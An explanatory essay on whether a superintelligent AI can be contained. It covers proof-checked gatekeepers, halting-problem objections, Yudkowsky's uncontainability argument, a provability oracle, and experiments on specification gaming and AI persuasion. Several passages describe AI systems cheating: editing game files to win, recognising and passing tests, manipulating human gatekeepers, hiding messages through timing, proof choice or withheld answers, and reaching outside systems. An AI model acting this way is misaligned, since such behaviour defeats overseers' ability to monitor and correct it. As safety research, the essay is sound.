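A correct proof can still mislead if the world model leaves something out. Suppose our gate let a new message replace a Pending one. The table would have the same twelve next states, and the proof would still hold. But an AI could wait until the human had read a harmless message, then replace it just before the human pressed the button. The gate would count the new message as approved, because the model includes the button press but not what the human read.

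Ammann expects this kind of problem to take up more human attention as AI does more of the proving, because people will then mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also plans monitors that compare what happens while a system runs with what the world model allows.

### The programme in 2026

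The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has backed this work with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and should run until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

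ARIA has since said, in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that it would stop investing in specialised systems to use its tools and would build better tools instead, because general AI models were improving so quickly. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that this moved £18 million into tooling. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

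ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme puts cybersecurity first. Its web page advertised a funding call, open until 1 July 2026, for some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. ARIA dropped a planned call for projects applying the programme's methods to physical systems.

ARIA's change of course weakens the case that the scheme could contain the most powerful AI systems in practice, though it doesn't count against the mathematics. Even a perfect gate is no help if developers connect their systems to the internet without one. Tegmark and Omohundro foresaw this problem and called for global standards requiring makers of powerful hardware to refuse unproved code, much as drug regulators keep untested medicines off the market, but no such standards exist.

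Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would get good at writing proofs has held up well. They reported that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 percent of Metamath theorems in 2020 and that one from Meta proved 82.6 percent in 2022. In November 2025 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes machine-checkable proofs for mathematical olympiad problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released earlier that year, learned to split a theorem into smaller goals. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested this approach because two searches of size $2^n$ take much less computation than one of size $2^{2n}$. With $n = 20$, the two smaller searches cover about two million candidates in total, while the large one covers about a trillion.

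Proving that a large piece of software is secure is a different task from proving an olympiad theorem, and humans have had impressive but few successes at it. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But the effort needed to write such proofs has historically risen steeply as systems get larger. ARIA is betting that AI can change this, though Ammann says that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. An AI that withheld proofs couldn't get insecure software past the checker, but it could leave users without any verified software to run.

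### The objection from the halting problem

Some computer scientists argue that the project can't succeed even in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

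Suppose, they say, that somebody had a procedure called Harm that could always tell whether a program would harm humans. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and build a new program as follows:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    harm humans
```

Running $T$ is harmless because it happens in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when $T$ stops, since only then does it reach the second line. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether $T$ stops. But Turing showed that no procedure can determine this in every case, so Harm cannot exist either.

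Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that at least one harmful action is available to it. Predicting what it will do is then as hard as predicting what arbitrary programs do. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem in every case and that any practical method must accept some error, however small.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, accepts the theorem, which is close to one that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. But it points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. It is easy to prove that a program written to print "I am not dangerous" and stop will do that. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER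 adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the world and work on problems such as epidemics and climate change. It is reasonable to doubt that verification can scale that far, but the theorem doesn't support the doubt. A program can work on a hard problem without being able to run every possible program, and its designers can guarantee that it stops by giving it a time limit. CSER concedes that a program predictable in principle may still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

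The busy beaver problem gives some support to both sides. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues cited about forty programs, each with only five internal states, that nobody had proved would run forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a machine-checked proof. So people can answer questions about particular programs even when no method answers them for every program, but this case took decades, and its programs are far simpler than any useful AI.

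The theorem depends on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control system that stops every harmful program and allows every harmless one. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme aims only to stop the harmful ones. It rejects any program that lacks a proof, including many harmless ones. The halting problem doesn't rule this out, and even a system that simply rejected every program would stop all the harmful ones.

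The proof for our gate covers every sequence of inputs the AI could send, so we don't need to predict what the AI will do. But the gate can't determine whether an approved message will cause harm once it leaves the gate. If the specification rules out harm in general, rather than one well-defined output, we again face the difficulty of prediction.

### A newer impossibility result

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a different limit. Rina Panigrahy works at Google Research and Vatsal Sharan at the University of Southern California. They show that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

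- It is *safe*, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted*, meaning that people accept as an established assumption that it is safe.
- It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which here means that it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof resembles Kurt Gödel's proof of his incompleteness theorem. In the simplest case, the system $A$ always gives an output and never behaves randomly. Consider a program $G$ that runs $A$ on the question of whether $G$ always stops. $G$ goes into an endless loop if $A$ outputs yes, and stops at once otherwise.

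A safe $A$ can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. So $G$ stops. People who trust $A$ can use this reasoning as a short proof that $G$ stops, but $A$ can never say so. They can therefore solve a problem that $A$ can't, so $A$ is not an AGI in the sense defined above.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of the result that applies to finite computers, using the problem of finding paths through a finite network. For any size $T$, they construct a network of that size and ask whether one point can be reached from another. A safe and trusted system that runs for much less than $T$ steps has to answer "don't know", yet there is a short proof, relying on the system's safety, that the answer is no. They prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities, if the system always finishes and its probabilities are roughly accurate.

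Panigrahy and Sharan use strict definitions, and they say looser ones might allow a system to have all three properties. They also note that the result concerns the worst case. The problems they construct refer to the system that has to solve them, and a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of other problems. Their definition of safety covers false claims, not harmful actions, so the theorem doesn't show that a safe system must eventually do damage.

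A containment scheme that uses $A$ as its verifier will therefore never approve $G$, even though $G$ is harmless. The designers could get $G$ approved by adding the missing fact about it as an axiom. But this produces a new verifier, and the same construction then yields another harmless program that the new verifier can't approve.

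## The case that real settings always leave further options

The proof about the gate covers every entry in its table. But a physical gate would be a box of electronics in a room, with a human at the button, and the table includes neither the room nor the human's weaknesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, argues that almost every real setting has this problem. He accepts that nobody can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, but he thinks a real contest nearly always offers moves beyond those in the rules, and that we can't count on thinking of them before a more intelligent opponent does.

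### Logical games and real ones

In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky uses the term "logical game" for a game with nothing outside it, whose rules we imagine to be the only laws of physics. His example is chess. The universe of logical chess consists of a board and two "Cartesian" players, minds that choose moves but have no bodies. Nobody can drug a player or rearrange the pieces behind their back, because those actions don't exist. Conditions 1 and 4 of the solved-game argument therefore hold by stipulation.

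In a real game of chess, condition 4 holds only as far as somebody enforces it. Yudkowsky lists a dozen things a real player could do. The mildest is to pick the legal move most likely to fool this particular opponent, which is useless against perfect play but works on people. Others break rules that a referee could enforce, and a few get around the referee, by bribery or by sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The last is to ignore the game and get whatever the win was for in some other way, which a defender who thinks only about not losing at chess would miss.

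Arbital is a website for explaining difficult subjects, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI. Its page *Cognitive uncontainability* grants that people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that no machine can then do better than draw against them. But it adds that the human is safe only as long as the machine can't use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face.

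The example is silly, but it shows where the two sides disagree. Both accept that $u(s^*,t) \ge v$ for every strategy $t$ that the rules allow. They disagree about whether those are the strategies the opponent really has.

### What makes a domain rich

Yudkowsky calls a setting a rich domain, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that two things are true of it:

1. It has too many possible strategies, arranged too irregularly, for us to search out all the best ones.
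2. What we know about how it works doesn't let us easily rule out some event, or rule out that somebody could bring about some goal.

Logical tic-tac-toe has neither feature. A person can search all of it, and its rules allow nothing except placing noughts and crosses in nine squares. Logical chess has the first feature, since nobody can search all its positions. Yudkowsky still doesn't count it as rich, presumably because its rules exclude so much. A bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares, and no sequence of moves can affect anything outside the game. But we know the rules without knowing whether White can force a win, so even logical chess has a little of the second feature.

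He sketches an order from the narrowest domain to the richest: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet, the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go, although Go has vastly more positions. This is because the rules of Go specify what can happen in every position, whereas no rulebook covers the table, room and person that are part of a real tic-tac-toe game.

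Yudkowsky thinks nearly everything real is rich because physical things constantly affect one another. A pebble thrown on Earth, for example, pulls very slightly on the Moon. He says that to give an example of an indisputably narrow domain, we generally have to use logical tic-tac-toe, because tic-tac-toe played in the real world isn't indisputably narrow.

He also recommends that AI designers assume something smarter than they are will look for the tiniest loophole in their reasoning. They should be slow to call a domain narrow, and make a note whenever safety depends on its being narrow. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the list of moves is complete, but someone could follow it and still believe that many real domains are narrow.

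### Strategies we would not recognise

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't foresee all the strategies it might use, usually because it is smarter than we are. A person who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves.

Arbital points out that an agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter, if it searches parts of the domain that humans find difficult. The ring attack on KataGo, which came from a program that loses to amateurs, fits this description.

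Unpredictable strategies don't always defeat a defence. The checkers program can't predict its opponents, but it never loses. Uncontainability threatens a defender whose safety depends on having thought of everything. Whether a defender can avoid depending on that is a separate question.

Strong cognitive uncontainability goes further, because the agent's strategies rely on facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise them as successful even if we saw them in advance. Arbital gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but not an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner. An air conditioner works because compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it, so the machine can shed heat outdoors and absorb heat indoors. Someone who didn't know this would have no reason to expect the machine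 to cool anything, however clever they were and however long they studied the sketch.

A strong chess move is different, because a player who couldn't have found it still knows the rules and can see that it works once somebody shows them the replies. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme relies on checking being easier than finding. With the air conditioner, checking fails too, because the checker lacks one of the premises. An 11th-century scholar might have correctly proved that no arrangement of shade, wind and river water could make a house cold in August, but the proof wouldn't have ruled out cooling it with a compressor.

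The main argument for expecting strong uncontainability generalizes from history. People of the 10th century could not have anticipated what people of the 20th would do, though they were the same species, so Yudkowsky asks why we should be the first generation to know the real laws of the universe. He adds that some domains clearly contain many unknowns. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it.

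He also gives arguments on the other side. We know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand where they come from, so we can be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that allows travel faster than light, because such travel would make their absence even harder to explain.

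The lead example seems to weaken the induction. People in the 11th century had practically no theory of heat, let alone a well-tested one that ruled out air conditioners. Modern physics and chemistry do rule out particular things, and people have tested those limits many times. So the history gives us good reason to expect surprises where we are ignorant, as we are about psychology, and less reason to expect them where a precise theory rules them out.

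Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of how much intelligence might do with a few clues is his own 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. It begins in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and the stars one night start to brighten and dim. The summary accompanying Rational Animations' 2024 film of the same name describes humanity receiving a slow trickle of bits from an alien civilisation, and says the point is how much strategic advantage a superintelligence could have even under tight constraints. The story makes that possibility vivid, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely the possibility is.

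### At least one chance in three

Yudkowsky proposes, as a working claim, that any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than a proof oracle's should be given at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable. The oracle, an imaginary machine from his *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, can only submit proofs of pre-chosen theorems to a checker. This claim replaces "almost all real domains might be rich", which is too vague to act on.

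Yudkowsky offers no calculation behind the number and describes the claim as a work in progress. The claim is also weaker than saying that real settings *always* leave further options. Someone could accept it and still think that a given containment system would more likely than not leave a superintelligence with no strategy its designers had missed. Elsewhere he lists as an open question whether we could ever reasonably be 80 percent confident, or only 20 percent, that we had contained an AI in a sandbox without rich output channels.

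Still, a one-in-three chance of having missed a strategy is a high risk for a system that must never fail. The claim would matter for policy even if the true figure were a tenth of Yudkowsky's minimum. It does need some evidence that agents find options outside the intended game, and several cases provide it, none involving a superintelligence.

### A tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents

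In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class on AI at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Students could write their programs however they liked, and most wrote ones that searched through possible continuations. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, in which a computer makes varied copies of a program, keeps those that score best, and repeats.

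*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the network used an exponential function to turn its output into the coordinates of a square, which let it name squares over a wide range. For scale, $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 and $e^{20}$ is about 485 million. Networks that opened with an extremely distant move won a lot of games because their opponents enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. A program that stored every square of a board 485 million squares wide would need more than $10^{17}$ entries.

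This may not have been cheating. Lehman and colleagues call the distant moves "non-existent", but faraway squares on an infinite board exist just as near ones do. On that reading, the network followed the rules of the game, and condition 3 failed because the opponents had a strategy but could no longer carry it out. Their strategy ran on a machine with finite memory, a limit that doesn't exist in tic-tac-toe as an abstract game.

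The win didn't involve any cleverness, either. The network had no information about its opponents' memory. It made a strange move and the tournament software recorded a win, so the next generation made more moves like it.

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such anecdotes. In one, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The software applied so much force that the number overflowed its allotted memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored the landing as very gentle. In another, programs were scored on how closely their output matched target files, and one program deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors a perfect score.

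A third example is closer to containment. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and removed the faster ones. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during it. When he made the inputs resemble those of the programs' normal environment, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking each lineage and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

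### A circuit that became a radio

Unlike software, which at least has a specification somewhere, physical devices have more properties than anyone writes down, and an experiment with transistors shows how many of those properties can matter. Bird and Layzell's 2002 paper *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A capacitor usually sets that rate, but Bird and Layzell wanted to do without one. They had ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could wire them together in a great many ways. A computer proposed wirings, and the equipment built and measured each one in real hardware.

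The target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second. Each circuit's score was

$$\begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60 \text{ Hz}, \\ a & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest frequencies in twenty samples, and $k$ a constant. The second term rewards a frequency that is both steady and close to the target. The first term rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell had added it because transistor networks almost never oscillate by chance, and without some reward for a partial success evolution had nothing to work with.

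Ten of the twenty runs produced a real oscillator within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

The experimenters had set the threshold at 60 Hz so that the hum of the British mains supply, at 50 Hz, wouldn't count as oscillation. They had anticipated and blocked one stray signal, but a different one got in.

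Other circuits depended on equipment that wasn't meant to be part of them. Some stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the measuring oscilloscope, because current was flowing to ground through it. Some oscillated until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Swapping the transistors for supposedly identical ones could change a circuit's frequency by as much as 30 percent. Simulations of the successful circuits didn't oscillate, even though they included all the stray capacitance the team expected to find.

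Bird and Layzell conclude that an unconstrained process of this kind may exploit any physical property that affects the circuit. They contrast it with simulation, where a programmer has to specify every way the device and its surroundings can interact, so no new kind of sensor can appear. This is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between real and logical games. But the memory crash and the overflowing aeroplane brake suggest a small correction. A simulation allows only the interactions in its code, and those include the effects of mistakes in the code and the limits of the computer running it.

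### Language models offered a way to cheat

Evolution stumbles on loopholes. A language model can read about one and decide to use it. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, gave three models (o1, o3-mini and r1) this position, with Cross to move:

```
 O | X | O
---+---+---
 X | O | X
---+---+---
   |   |
```

Nought threatens to complete both diagonals, and Cross can block only one. By backward induction the position is a loss for Cross, and no legal move helps against the perfect opponent the prompt described. But the prompt also described files containing the board, the rules and the opponent's program, and it listed editing a file as one of the available actions. The game and files were hypothetical, and each model only gave one reply saying what it would do.

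Averaged over six different instructions, o3-mini proposed editing a file in 37.1 percent of replies, r1 in 27.5 percent and o1 in 17.5 percent. These averages depend heavily on the choice of instructions. When the models were given only a description of the game, none of them proposed an edit. When they were also told that their aim was to win, only o3-mini did, in 6 percent of replies. An instruction to always find a creative way to win, even when it looks hopeless, raised the rate to about three quarters. When the instruction was never to consider a losing move, the models chose to quit the session in more than half of replies.

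Malmqvist acknowledges that describing the files and the edit command may have given the models the idea, and that the experiment has no human comparison. The first problem limits what the results show about rich domains. Yudkowsky worries about options that nobody has identified, but the experiment tests whether a model will take an option outside the game after being told about it.

Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research reported in 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, exploit loopholes in a chess task. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, cite that work but consider its setting a "toy" one. They built eight settings of their own, five of which don't involve programming. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files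 is empty. In another, a sales agent can reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every frontier model they tested exploited most of the eight settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after training by trial and error on reasoning problems. The training raised the rate of exploits by 32 to 170 percent. Telling a model not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate, but not to zero. Like Malmqvist, though, they deliberately made the exploits easy to find, to measure how inclined models are to use them. They say they might therefore miss more complex behaviour.

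Such behaviour hasn't stayed in invented settings. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real outside systems.

### Settings that nobody had closed

A defender of closed containment can reply that the experiments are weak evidence about containment, since nobody running them was trying to build a closed system. The students in Austin could have stopped the memory attack by refusing moves beyond some distance. Bird and Layzell removed the usual constraints of electronic design to see what evolution would do without them, and they say that restoring constraints makes circuits easier to understand. In the language-model tests, the researchers planted the loopholes themselves.

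The anecdotes are also a biased sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and printed what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection shows that such surprises happen, but not how often. In most of the stories, the researchers also closed the loophole once they saw it.

This reply is right that the experiments don't measure how likely a careful team is to overlook something in a system it has tried hard to seal. But I don't think it removes the worry, because the students left their programs' memory undefended only because they hadn't thought of defending it. Similarly, the designers in the radio experiment had already thought about mains hum, but they hadn't thought of radio signals. Trying to close a system helps with the openings that somebody thinks of, and a proof helps with all the openings in its world model, but Yudkowsky's argument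 is about the openings that neither covers.

### Influence that nobody can use

The other reply is that not every effect gives an opponent an option. A 100-gram pebble's gravity accelerates the Moon by about $4.5 \times 10^{-29}$ metres per second squared. If nothing else acted on the Moon, that pull would take a year to move it by roughly the width of a large atomic nucleus, and throwing the pebble changes the pull by only a minute fraction. Yudkowsky concedes that this connection seems useless even to a superintelligence, because we don't think it could isolate any effect it could control. So even though everything affects everything else, that doesn't by itself make every domain rich, because an opponent needs effects it can control.

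Chaos lets small influences grow into large ones, which might seem to help the opponent, but it also makes aiming harder. In the pinball game that AI Impacts analysed, for instance, nobody can place the ball precisely enough to choose where it will be after a dozen bounces.

In the comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, several readers objected that controlling a system doesn't require predicting it far ahead. A person could guide the ball between the disks by hand, correcting it as it went, and fusion researchers confine violently unstable plasma by reacting very fast. One commenter pointed out that somebody who needed a high score would stop playing pinball and start tampering with the machine, and offered nine ways to do it, including magnets, a credit card to open the back, and a doctored photograph of the score. These methods are like the chess moves on Yudkowsky's list,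 and no theorem about bouncing balls rules them out.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if the existence of unpredictable systems stopped a superintelligence from making effective plans, it would stop humans too, yet humans do plan effectively. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than us, someone would have to show that we have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, and continued progress in science makes that hard to believe.

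These objections are convincing for an agent loose in the world but less so for one in a box. Steering a ball by hand, or plasma with magnets, takes a sensor to track the system and a fast way to push it, and a containment system is meant to remove both. The evolved radio also needed feedback, since evolution scored each wiring on the real hardware and kept what worked well. And the radio only *received* signals. An AI trying to send a message by varying the currents in its own chips would have to produce something that an outside device could decode. Unless information came back in, it couldn't learn by trial and error whether it was succeeding, so it would have to work out the method in advance from what it knew about its hardware and surroundings. Yudkowsky wouldn't rule that out, but it is much harder than what the evolved radio did.

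One commenter on the pinball post drew a similar conclusion from Go, where even an infinitely intelligent player who can only place stones will lose to an average human who starts with enough extra ones. The commenter argued that people could therefore control AI by limiting its information and its means of acting. Another replied that people who don't worry about the danger are giving AI systems as much of both as they can.

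To be useful, a boxed AI also has to produce output that a person reads. The AI can try to influence that person's mind, and human psychology is Yudkowsky's standard example of a domain full of unknown pathways. He leaves open whether any restriction on an AI's inputs and outputs could keep it from influencing human psychology while also leaving its other influences on the world too few and too weak to be useful to it.

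## The case that closed containment works but is of little use

Yudkowsky does think one design might hold a superintelligence. He calls it the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, and he arrives at it through a dialogue between two characters. Alice proposes a safe AI, Bob points out a way for it to do harm, and Alice takes away whatever made that possible. By the time Bob runs out of objections to the AI's safety, he can no longer see what anyone would do with it. (Yudkowsky wrote only the first half of the dialogue in full. The rest is notes, where some objections are a single line.)

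### A sealed chamber on the Moon

Alice begins with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob contrasts it with a genie, which carries out tasks in the world. A genie that could build nanotechnology might protect people from other dangerous AIs. An oracle couldn't, unless somebody asked it how to build a genie, and that answer would be no easier to make safe than the genie itself. So Bob asks how much safer the restriction makes the AI. If an oracle were only 0.01 percent safer than a genie, he says, it wouldn't be worth giving up what the genie could do.

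Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and only a single radio link for sending answers. The AI can no longer move anything, so people lose any physical work it would have done. Bob replies that the currents in its transistors also affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware underneath, which would make those currents very hard to use. Keeping this secret barely reduces the AI's usefulness, since hardly anyone would want to ask it about the machine it runs on.

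Neither restriction protects the person who reads the answers. Bob says the AI could manipulate that person, and Alice proposes not telling it about humans. The AI would then have no ready-made knowledge of psychology, but it also couldn't advise people on medicine, law or politics. The proposal might not even work, because people wrote the AI's code and Bob thinks the AI could deduce a great deal from it.

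### What a human reader adds

Existing models already give us reason to take Bob's worry about manipulation seriously. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six models against human persuaders in experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated it again.

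The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models beat them by another 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

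The models averaged 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so the limit removed the AI's advantage over experts without making it unpersuasive. Readers were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with readers' sense that their partner had lied.

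The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. Nobody had told them to guard against a dangerous AI. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later. But one bad decision by a guard is enough for containment to fail, so the fading helps only if the decision can wait.

In the table for the gate described earlier, the human's approval is a single input. The table doesn't list the texts that might lead a human to approve something harmful, and nobody could write such a list.

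### Counting the messages

Alice next restricts the AI to an answer of a few bits. It can no longer argue, promise, threaten or hand over a blueprint, but people also lose its explanations and designs. They get only its choice among a few alternatives.

With $n$ bits of output there are at most $2^n$ different messages. One bit allows two. A 1,000-byte text has 8,000 bits, which allows $2^{8000}$ messages, a number with 2,409 digits. Most would be gibberish, but 1,000 bytes is enough for about 170 words of English, or three messages of the length that the restricted models wrote in the persuasion study. Designers can decide in advance how to respond to each of two messages, much as we checked all twelve entries in the gate's table, but they can't do that for $2^{8000}$.

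The count has to include everything the receiver can observe. Bob next objects that timing can also carry information. If the answer is one bit but the AI can send it in any of 1,024 different seconds, the AI has $2 \times 1{,}024 = 2{,}048$ messages to choose from, or 11 bits. Alice's remedy is to have the answer always arrive at a fixed moment. The count then goes back to two, and people lose only the chance of hearing sooner.

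Even then, limiting the number of messages doesn't make any of them safe. One bit can launch a missile if somebody has connected it to the launcher. Alice would use her few bits to ask which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI, which is almost as consequential.

Suppose one policy would lead to an outcome worth $v_1$ and the other to a worse one, worth $v_2$, and people can't tell which is which. Tossing a coin gives them an average of $(v_1+v_2)/2$. An honest AI picks the better policy and a hostile one picks the worse, so compared with the coin,

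$$\underbrace{v_1 - \frac{v_1+v_2}{2}}_{\text{gain if honest}} \;=\; \frac{v_1-v_2}{2} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{v_1+v_2}{2} - v_2}_{\text{loss if hostile}}.$$

A more important question increases the answer's potential benefit and harm by the same amount. People can limit the harm by offering the AI only policies they would accept, but if the two policies are nearly equally good, they hardly need the AI to choose between them.

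Alice suggests that the AI would have no reason to lie, because it can't coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet. Bob says it can, and mentions a proof without giving it. If Bob is right, any answer it gives might be an attempt to steer the world towards a hostile AI.

### Theorems chosen in advance

Alice's final version removes the need to trust the answer. People choose a theorem beforehand and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. The AI submits a proof to a checker. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this system might work.

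It avoids the symmetry in the policy question because a hostile AI can't get a false proof past the checker. The AI can withhold a proof, but then people know no less than before, as long as they don't treat a 0 as evidence that the statement is false.

Nobody is allowed to read the proof, because a theorem can have many valid proofs and the AI could hide a message in which one it chooses. If a proof has 100 places where two steps could go in either order, the AI can choose among $2^{100}$ versions. The checker outputs 1 for all of them, which removes any such message.

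Closed containment gives up nearly everything people hoped to get from a superintelligence. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if people had always had such a machine. But he works at MIRI, and he thinks its AI research would be only a week or a month ahead, because most of the work is in thinking up the theorems.

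Yudkowsky draws the general lesson that people who propose a restricted AI should say exactly how they would use it to save the world, because the details often show that the plan is either unsafe or of no obvious use. Bob's standard of usefulness is therefore much higher than most people's. He wants something that would change how the arrival of superintelligence turns out, and an AI could do a great deal of good without meeting that standard.

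### When the oracle declines to answer

A commenter on Yudkowsky's page pointed out that the oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. We can turn the question "does this theorem have a proof of at most a million symbols?" into a formula whose variables encode the proof. Another comment questioned whether readers would easily see why it is useful to know that a formula has a solution without seeing the solution.

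We can recover the solution by asking more questions. Take the formula "a or b, but not both", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. Its solutions are 10 and 01. We ask whether any solution starts with 1, and an honest solver answers yes. We ask whether any starts with 11, and it answers no, so 10 is a solution. One question per variable is enough, so a machine limited to one-bit answers can still give us an 8,000-bit solution in 8,000 questions.

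If the solver always does its best, our questions determine which solution comes out. But the commenter noted that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. In the example, it could decline to show that a solution starts with 1. We would then ask about 0, get a yes, and end up with 01, so the AI would have chosen the solution without giving a false answer.

The provability oracle has the same weakness. For every theorem the AI can prove, it can output a 1 or a 0, and nobody can tell whether a 0 means that it found no proof or withheld one. With $k$ such theorems it can produce $2^k$ patterns. It seems far-fetched that the AI would use such a pattern to hide a message for a human reader. More plausibly, it could use the pattern to choose which discoveries people make, and in what order.

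### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems have since started to prove theorems that mathematicians care about, so we can test whether a theorem-proving machine would be of little use. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42 percent come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

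The release also shows why the checking matters. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count another fourteen that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

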